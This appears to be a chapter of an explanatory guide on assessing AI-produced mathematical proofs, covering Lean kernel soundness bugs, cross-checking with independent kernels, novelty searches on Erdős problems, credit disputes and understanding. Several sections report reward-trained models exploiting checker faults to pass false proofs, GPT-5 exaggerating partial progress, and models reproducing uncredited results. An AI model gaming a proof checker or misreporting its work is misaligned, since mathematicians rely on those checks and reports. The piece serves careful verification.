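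Other proof assistants have the same problem. In 2026, a researcher working with Claude found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. But other people found faults in that kernel the same year, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a kernel has no faults. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson helped create another proof assistant, Isabelle. In his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he comments on the Collatz bug and notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

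### How much a second kernel helps

De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works. The false proof relied on a bug in each of two programs, so a fixed version of either program would have stopped it. Each additional kernel makes an attack harder, because the same file has to pass every kernel's check.

How much a second kernel reduces the chance of accepting a false proof depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each of two kernels has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. If the second kernel is a copy of the first, the chance is still one in a thousand.

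Real kernels fall between these extremes. Lean4lean, the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its treatment of inductive types was translated from the official kernel. Nanoda accepted the false proof based on the fifth fault in the table, even though its code is separate. The memory fault affected only kernels that use Lean's memory management, so a kernel written from scratch in another language was safe from it. Writing a new kernel therefore protects well against coding mistakes, but less well against a misunderstanding of Lean's rules that two programmers may share.

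Proving that a kernel follows the rules can reveal shared misunderstandings. Carneiro has proved parts of lean4lean correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug. Lean now comes with two fully verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, as well as lean4lean and nanoda. Comparator's strictest setting runs several independent kernels, and the manual recommends it whenever a proof's author may be malicious.

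The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site for Lean kernels, had 36 entries in November 2026, including variants of the same program. It tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel judged all of them correctly, while nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean4lean accepted no invalid proofs but wrongly rejected seven valid ones. So when two kernels disagree, the theorem may still be correct, and somebody has to work out which kernel made the mistake.

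Additional checks take little processor time, so speed is a poor reason to rely on a single kernel for an important result. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes about one. The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 is to make outside checking routine, with one command that runs every kernel that comes with Lean.

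### Why a strong search finds rare faults

A fault can sit in a proof assistant for years without causing trouble, because mathematicians who want a real proof have no reason to write the strange code that triggers it. According to Lean's developers, all three of the faults that OpenAI reported require deliberately constructed input. An agent that searches on a large scale is more likely to come across such a fault. If each attempt has a small chance p of triggering one, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

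$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If p is one in a million, a mathematician who makes a thousand attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of ever seeing the fault, while a system that makes a million attempts has about a 63 percent chance. A million attempts is realistic, since AlphaProof repeated its training cycle millions of times. The formula also assumes that p never changes, but during training p can rise sharply after the first success, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

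The difficulty of the problems also affects how likely an accepted proof is to be valid. Suppose an agent tries 4,000 open problems and gets two false proofs past the checker. If it also finds 400 real proofs, about one accepted result in 200 is wrong. If the problems are so hard that it finds only two real proofs, half of the accepted results are wrong. A sound system has no valid proof of a false statement, so an agent told only to prove one can succeed only through a fault. The same checker may therefore be less reliable on famous conjectures than on exercises.

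These calculations treat attempts as random. An agent that deliberately looks for a fault can do much better, and OpenAI's models found three when someone used them this way. After Selsam reported the equality bug, an OpenAI agent built two different false proofs from it. Limiting what the agent may write reduces the risk, since most known kernel faults need code that sends unusual data to the kernel, which a proof made of ordinary tactics does not do. But the DeepSeek case shows that a model can also find a fault while it is only being trained to prove theorems.

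### Does a passed check settle the matter?

Even Comparator's strictest check is reliable only if Lean's logic is consistent, the sandbox is secure, the computer works properly, Comparator itself is correct, and no single file can get an invalid proof past every kernel. The challenge file must also mean what people think it means, which Comparator cannot check.

People who know Lean well disagree about how worrying this is. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two of them, who sign as Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it and take 48 hours or more to find the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement would count.

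Max, who has worked in formal methods and computer security, is betting that this will happen. Companies are training models to write Lean proofs, and models trained for reward often learn to cheat. Max adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company searched for all the bugs it reported or whether its models found some of them while trying to earn a reward. Both agree that Lean's designers did not build it to keep out malicious agents. Böving said something similar during the discussion of Hanson's proof: everyday Lean is a fast version that assumes a well-meaning user, and its weaknesses against a hostile one are "systemic and likely unfixable". He sees this as the reason to have a separate checker.

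Thomas, who writes and reviews the kind of code that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would expose a false proof quickly. Comparator's exported text cannot run code, so experts can load it into a clean copy of Lean and examine it however they like. A false proof is also likely to behave strangely under some test. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Everyone who reviewed that disproof noticed the cheating, according to Max, and so did Claude.

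Thomas's argument is convincing for short proofs but weaker for very long ones, and Thomas worries most about a small exploit hidden in a huge file. AI-written Lean proofs can run to millions of lines, so experts would have to rely on programs to search them for anything suspicious. They would also need a reason to look. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would attract suspicion at once, but a false proof of a minor lemma that everyone expects to be true might not.

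A passed check is still much stronger evidence than a referee's approval, especially when several up-to-date kernels agree, but it depends on the versions of the programs used. A check with Comparator and nanoda would have accepted the Collatz disproof in mid-July but rejected it in August. Anyone who publishes a machine-checked result should therefore keep the exported proof and list the kernels that accepted it, with their versions, so that anyone can rerun the check after the next bug is found. The Arena's test suite includes a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, and the official kernel rechecks it in about 11 minutes.

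## Finding out whether the result is new

A proof that passes every kernel may still prove a known result, because a kernel checks only whether the theorem follows from the axioms. Lean's `exact?` command searches Mathlib for a theorem that matches the current goal, but Mathlib contains only a small part of published mathematics. Someone has to search the rest, which includes scanned papers, paywalled journals, competition archives and passing remarks that no index lists.

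### The ten "solved" problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's website. It starts with a set A of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r *different* members must make up a positive share of all whole numbers. Sawhney thought this looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they searched for more.

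eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order of the posts that followed. On October 12 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5 Pro's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" problem 339, in quotation marks, by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke followed with the results of the wider search: ten problems that were "listed as open", and significant partial progress on eleven others. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had all been open for decades.

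The problems were listed as open, but they were not "previously unsolved". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the other researchers deleted most of theirs and admitted the mistake.

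In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke explained that they gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of every problem marked open and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, regardless of the label. It found published solutions to ten problems, partial progress on ten more, and a misprint in the statement of another. They never saw it pretend to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

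These searches were harder than they sound. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that has since been cited about 700 times. Problem 1043 is about the region of the plane where a polynomial takes values of size at most 1. The question is whether the region's shadow on some line must have length at most 2. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, because every shadow of one such region is longer than 2.386. He said so in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary, so a keyword search would probably have missed it.

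GPT-5 sometimes added a step of its own. A partial result on problem 750 required that any m points of a certain infinite graph include almost m/2 with no links between them. The published theorem instead gave almost m points that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 added the step of taking the larger group, which contains at least half of those points. On problem 848, it contributed a new idea, which Sawhney and Sellke combined with suggestions from three commenters on the website to settle the problem. Of the results in their account, this one is closest to what Weil had announced.

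### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Bloom attaches a disclaimer to open problems saying that the label reflects his current belief, that there may be papers he does not know of, and that readers should search the literature before putting in much effort. Sawhney and Sellke say that in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper was titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", and Erdős posed thousands of problems, so the title gave little indication of which one it solved.

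Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but for some of them, somebody had only found or verified an old proof. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others also began to post about literature searches that had found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in the published literature. An open problem with several such posts is a better test of an agent than one whose literature nobody has searched.

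### Problem 707: an answer from 1947

Later that October, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) disproved a conjecture for which Erdős had offered $1,000. The conjecture concerns *Sidon sets*, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same difference. In {1, 2, 4}, for example, the differences are 1, 2 and 3. On a clock with seven hours, counting both forwards and backwards between these numbers gives each difference from 1 to 6 exactly once, which makes {1, 2, 4} a *perfect difference set*. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set by adding numbers and choosing a suitable clock size. Alexeev and Mixon proved that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} cannot be extended to a perfect difference set on a clock of any size.

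While writing up their counterexample, Alexeev and Mixon looked for evidence on a related conjecture and found a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall. The paper, published almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the problem, gives a different counterexample in a sentence after a theorem. A well-known book of unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before it states Erdős's conjecture, so Alexeev and Mixon wondered whether Hall's argument had a flaw that other people knew about. Neither was an expert in Lean, so they had ChatGPT write a formal proof of both counterexamples, which took about a week and more than 6,000 lines. Lean confirmed that Hall was right, but they could tell that the answer was old only from the date of his paper.

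They had searched the literature before starting, and no language model could find Hall's result even when told that it existed. They suspect that a paywall hid it. A web search for a sentence from the first page of Hall's paper finds the paper, but a search for text from later pages does not. Hall's remark on the related conjecture happens to be on the first page.

### Problem 397: an exam question

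Let B(n) be the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. For n from 1 to 6, it is 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. Problem 397 asks whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of others in only finitely many ways. Neel Somani, using ChatGPT, found infinitely many. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* gives a formula that works for every whole number a from 2 upwards. With c = 8a(a + 1) + 1, it is

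$$B(a)\times B(2a+2)\times B(c)=B(a+1)\times B(2a)\times B(c+1).$$

For a = 2 this becomes

$$6\times 924\times B(49)=20\times 70\times B(50).$$

A reader can check it with a pocket calculator. B(n + 1) is B(n) multiplied by 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1), so B(50) is B(49) multiplied by 2 × 99/50 = 3.96. The fraction (6 × 924)/(20 × 70) also equals 3.96.

DeepMind's agent Aletheia had already found the same solutions in December 2025. Somebody then recognized the problem as a variant of one from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also come up on MathOverflow, where Noam Elkies gave another construction, though it is unclear whether his produces infinitely many solutions. Checking the algebra would not have revealed any of this earlier work.

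### Problem 728: no earlier solution found

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333. He wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

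Their next attempt was problem 728, about factorials (4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The problem is to determine when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, and how large the gap a + b − n can be. For example, 4! × 3! = 144 divides 6! × 1! = 720, with a gap of 1. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, which Barreto announced on January 4, 2026.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes several steps in judging the result. The question on the website was vague, and commenters decided that the first proof answered only one reading of it. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the reading they had agreed on, and Aristotle completed a formal proof on January 6. This proof shows that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, with a and b both well below n. Some people thought a human observation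 had helped the model, until Barreto explained that he had not supplied one. Finally, the user KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one here and found none.

Tao accepted that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", with no earlier solution known. He suggested there was none because Erdős had misstated the problem, and people on the website had worked out what Erdős meant only a few months before.

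The method was much less new than the theorem. When forum members asked the number theorist Carl Pomerance about the proof, he replied that he could get a similar result by modifying one of his earlier papers, and he soon wrote a note doing so. Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct, and Barreto's account of his prompts supported the claim of autonomy. The claim of novelty still rests on a literature search that found no earlier proof, so a single old paper could overturn it.

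### Seven hundred problems and five new answers

DeepMind's study of 700 open Erdős problems shows how often a solution that seems new has already been found. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the problems from December 2 to 9, 2025. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Twelve of these were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 50 relied on a misreading of the question, as described earlier, which left 13 answers.

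The team then searched the literature on those 13 and sorted them:

| Result of the search | Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia's solution is the first known | 652, 1051 |
| Aletheia was first to solve one part | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Aletheia found its own solution, but an earlier one exists | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Aletheia found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes five new answers and eight old ones. The number of new answers had been as high as nine before the team and outside experts finished searching. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine gave the split as four new and nine old. Feng and colleagues found searching for earlier answers harder and slower than checking the proofs. They thought none of the five new answers would deserve a paper on its own. Problem 652, for instance, follows immediately from published results.

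A mathematician's new theorem rarely turns out to be old, but this happens often here. Feng and colleagues think many of the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently did not know that Erdős had asked the question. By the same reasoning, people may have found some of the five "new" answers years ago and never bothered to publish them.

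The team warns mainly about what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source. They read Aletheia's reasoning on the three rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that the solutions came from the published versions, but they could not rule out that the model had learned the ideas in training.

Another chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case where the match was exact. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan in effect asked GPT-5 how few networks can be drawn on the same n points so that, for any group of two or more points, at least one network has an odd number of links inside the group. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 networks are needed, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs no more than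 that, which gave them an exact answer to a question they had wondered about for years. Later they learned that Noga Alon had published the answer almost three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 had given them. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon's paper when it gave the proof, but GPT-5 Pro found the paper in a new session when asked what it knew about the question.

### The categories on Tao's wiki

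By early 2026 people were using "AI solved it" for all of these cases, and Tao started a public wiki to distinguish them. Its tables separate solutions that AI produced largely on its own from those it reached together with people. For AI-written solutions, they also record whether a later search found the same result, or part of it, in the literature. Literature searches, formalizations of known proofs and rewrites of existing arguments have their own tables.

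The count depends heavily on which categories it includes. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that, according to the wiki, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October. Most of that help was literature search. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

An entry can change category whenever somebody finds a relevant older paper. Feng and colleagues list problem 281 among the autonomous AI solutions, but say elsewhere in the same paper that its solution turned out to be redundant. Anyone who cites such a classification should give its date.

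### How to check whether a result is new

These cases suggest a procedure that people can follow without being experts on the problem, at least until the last two steps.

1. **Settle the question first.** Find Erdős's own wording, or whoever else's it is, and decide which version the proof answers. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether Aristotle's proof of that problem was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. A search for the wrong version proves nothing about the right one.
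2. **Search with the whole statement.** Give it to several language models in new sessions, and ask them to find a published solution even though the problem is supposedly open. Ask also for more general theorems and for the same idea in other fields, since problem 515 had its answer in a paper with different terminology.
3. **Look where the models can't.** Follow the citations of the paper that posed the problem, including papers behind paywalls and in other languages. Search competition archives and forums too. Even an author's memory is unreliable. Martin Hairer contributed a problem to the ten-lemma test that Aletheia took, having overlooked a partial proof in an archived copy of his own website.
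4. **Compare dates.** Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Epoch AI notes that, as of October 29, the models it had tested all had cutoffs before anyone solved any of the 17 solved problems on its list. The models therefore could not have learned those solutions in training. This does not rule out a forgotten solution from 1961.
5. **Search for the proof as well as the theorem.** Take its main lemma or construction and look for that on its own. This can show that a new theorem uses an old method.
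6. **Ask the person whose work it most resembles.** Pomerance needed only days to see how the proof of problem 728 related to his own.

Researchers reporting a result should state who searched for earlier solutions, where and when, because "nobody has found an earlier solution" is weak evidence of novelty if nobody looked. Even a good search leaves some doubt. Suppose that 8 of 13 correct answers are old, as in Feng and colleagues' study, and that a search finds three quarters of the old ones. It finds six and misses two, so two of the seven answers that still look new, or 29 percent, are old.

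There is much less doubt that a solution to a famous conjecture is new, because thousands of specialists would have noticed an earlier one. Searching the literature matters most for obscure problems, which are also the ones an agent working through a long list is most likely to solve.

### Who gets the credit

People who agree that a theorem is new may still disagree about whose idea it was. A Lean file records which lemmas a proof uses but not where the idea came from, so it cannot settle such a dispute.

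The argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the best-known example. Buckmaster and Anthropic's Alpöge had been working on the problem together but had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI heard about this work and then took up its method, Live Science reported in September 2026 in *Why would you ruin your career?* OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

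No one disputes that rumors of other people's solutions prompted OpenAI's search. Such a rumor helps a company decide which problem is worth millions of dollars of computing, but it does not supply a proof. People disagree about whether OpenAI also learned the method. A close resemblance between the two proofs would not be enough to show that it did, since both teams could have started from the same published work. The agents' 2.7 million messages and a record of the data that went into the model would be better evidence, but OpenAI controls both.

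In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, has a sound mathematical definition in four dimensions. Michael Douglas, David Gross and three other experts reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They accepted it but concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

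A team that checks carefully can also lose priority. Feng and colleagues held back their results until they had searched the literature, and in the meantime other people announced solutions to several of the same problems. On problem 397, the team had internal logs showing that Aletheia solved it first, but chose to give up the claim. If credit goes to whoever posts first, people have a reason to post before they search, as Barreto did with problem 333.

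People disagree about whether a model can be an author. Alexeev and Mixon listed ChatGPT and Lean as authors on some versions of their paper because ChatGPT had written nearly all of the formal proof. OpenAI put only the company's name on the unit distance paper, while Anthropic names Claude as an author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's November article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. But Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, says AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers.

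Feng and colleagues argue that people should write the papers even when all the mathematics comes from a model, because an author is responsible for attributing ideas correctly as well as for the proof. The argument is as much practical as moral, since a reader who suspects that a proof repeats earlier work can ask a human author to search again and correct the paper.

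## Judging what a correct proof adds to understanding

A proof can be valid, new and faithful to the question, and still leave mathematicians with no idea why the theorem is true. Take the fact that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Lean accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp                                         -- true for n = 0
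  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring    -- k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)²
```

Algebra is enough to prove that the first k odd numbers add up to k², but people learn more from a picture. Adding one row and one column to a square of k² dots takes 2k + 1 new dots, which is the next odd number. Someone who has seen this may wonder what the layers of a cube look like. A long machine-made proof can pass the kernel's check without anyone having found a picture like this for it.

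### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture gave mathematicians a new idea. The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points can be one unit apart, and Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By Pythagoras's theorem, a point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at distance √65, such as the one 8 steps up and 1 across. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives its n points about 8n unit distances.

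Larger numbers do better. 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying by another prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of directions, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But the distance grows too, and the grid has to grow with it. The best choice yields about

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. As Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains, Erdős thought this was the limit.

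The doubling comes from factoring. If i is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and each such prime gives a choice between two factors. OpenAI's model used larger number systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many factors and so give many choices at once. The construction needs ever larger suitable fields. According to Liu, the proof uses a Golod–Shafarevich argument, a method from the 1960s for showing that certain towers of number fields never end. The construction gives more than $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

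The prose proof was short enough for people to read, at 18 pages, and nine mathematicians verified and explained it. Liu reports that many consider the method new enough for one of the top journals. The 1.2 million lines of Lean are a poor measure of how hard the idea is, since most of them derive a known theorem.

Machine-made proofs can be much shorter still. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196. People had worked on the problem for 60 years, following Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. The model's proof used a different approach and was less than a page long. The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant arguments. Lichtman, Price, Tao and five others then wrote a paper on the problem and related questions.

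### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note and released the proof itself only as Lean code (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, and reading one at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years.

Checking the proof took a day. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written kernels had accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

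A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very valuable even if nobody understood it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them would then hold unconditionally. Maier notes that the hypothesis also gives the tightest possible bound on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, that grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. The guide deduces the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which is an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it reduces the inequality to thirteen statements and proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves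 everything, but nobody had yet written out the central part in a form that a number theorist could follow. A shortened Lean proof followed on November 25.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first reactions to Alpöge's proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil also posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft, so people could not rely on it. They could rely on Alpöge's proof because Lean had checked it, but they could not read it as they could Masullo's.

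### The Fields medallists' objection

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had warned about results like this in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

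The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new idea, because a person could rarely solve one without it. Other mathematicians then studied the idea in talks and discussions and simplified it until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If a company can get the solution without any of this, a growing list of solved problems no longer shows that anyone understands more. The medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also object that companies rush to announce results before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work.

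*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces the view that understanding is the real product of mathematics to the Fields medallist William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems to gain understanding or seek understanding to solve problems. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) puts himself among "a large fraction of mathematicians" who don't fit the medallists' description, and he does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

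He does share the medallists' belief that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

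He found that repeated differences of nth powers always end in a constant row of n!, which is 6 for cubes. He had not proved the theorem, but finding the pattern himself helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it at school. An agent's failed attempt can also clarify a problem, but only if somebody reads it, as mathematicians did with some of AlphaProof Nexus's unfinished proofs.

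Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends machine-made proofs more directly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a group of them can interpret a machine's proof as they would a difficult human one. The unit distance disproof supports him, but that case involved only 18 pages and nine readers. It is a poor guide to the Riemann proof, which is 250,000 pages long and will be a harder test.

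Software may help people read Lean proofs. François Charton of Axiom Math told Physics World that people can translate a Lean proof back into a sketch and lemmas that a mathematician can work with. He was responding to David Bessis, a former mathematician who argues that proofs made for Lean often give people little insight. The translation must be checked separately, though, because the prose can differ from the code, as it did for the Navier–Stokes proof.

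A checked proof also lets experts study the argument instead of looking for mistakes. Rubinstein could begin explaining the Riemann proof within a day. Where his guide has a gap, he can refer to the Lean code without worrying that the missing step is false.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the declaration about understanding but thinks it is too easy on mathematicians. In the second of the two responses, he writes that universities have long judged people by how many papers they publish, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing results. He also doubts that AI will remain limited to proving theorems. If models learn to explain and to ask good questions, the medallists' distinction will no longer separate human work from machine work.

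In October, 32 mathematicians discussed these incentives at a Harvard meeting. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, particularly when AI could supply the argument with little work, and that they reward people who turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. Liu goes further and ranks the people who explain an AI-assisted proof above those who used AI to find it.

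### What agents do in a shared Lean project

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, measured how agents' habits differ from people's. They used the histories of nine large Lean projects, which total more than 6,000 saved changes. At each point, they gave an agent the project as it then stood, told it to "take the next step", and compared its edits with what the human contributors had done.

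| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions that contained `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Typical size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Edits unconnected to others made at the same time | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Definitions deleted | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

The agents mostly looked for a `sorry` and filled it with a large block of proof. People made small changes to connected parts of the argument and often deleted things. People also worked more on the middle of a proof, which the agents tended to avoid. Intermediate lemmas there turn basic facts into the main theorem, and Gyevnár and DeDeo expect this part to contain the proof's central ideas.

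People often leave a `sorry` in place of a proof on purpose because they expect to change the statement. Of the unfinished statements that the agents chose to work on, between 25 and 48 percent later changed in the human version, so the agents would often have proved something the project no longer needed. The agents also rewrote unusual proofs in a more predictable style, which could remove the features that make a new method interesting.

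Gyevnár and DeDeo compared what agents and people did, but did not ask the projects' maintainers which version they preferred or found easier to read. The models are now several generations old, and a more detailed instruction might have changed their behavior. Gyevnár and DeDeo acknowledge that the agents interpreted a vague request reasonably, since Lean counts a project as complete when no `sorry` remains. When the agents could choose what to work on, they pursued the kind of progress that Lean can measure.

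### What the advisory group asks of companies

In September, OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has nine members, including Gowers. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members take no money for the work and accept no limits on their public statements apart from confidentiality. Hairer had signed the medallists' declaration.

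The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that continue, its advice depends on whether a mathematician fully understands the result. If so, that person should publish a paper and give talks in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should:

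- search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof where possible, with a challenge file for Comparator;
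- explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

*Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes a group's recommendation that a company whose model finds a proof should also pay for the work of understanding the result, through grants and conferences run by outside nonprofit organizations. The group wants mathematicians to direct that work.

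OpenAI followed part of this advice in its October release and promised to fund workshops, but it used its own repository. The Riemann release included a formal proof but no conventional paper. When written versions run to 250,000 pages, asking a model for a more readable draft may not be enough, which makes the group's request for funding more important.

### What to ask an agent for

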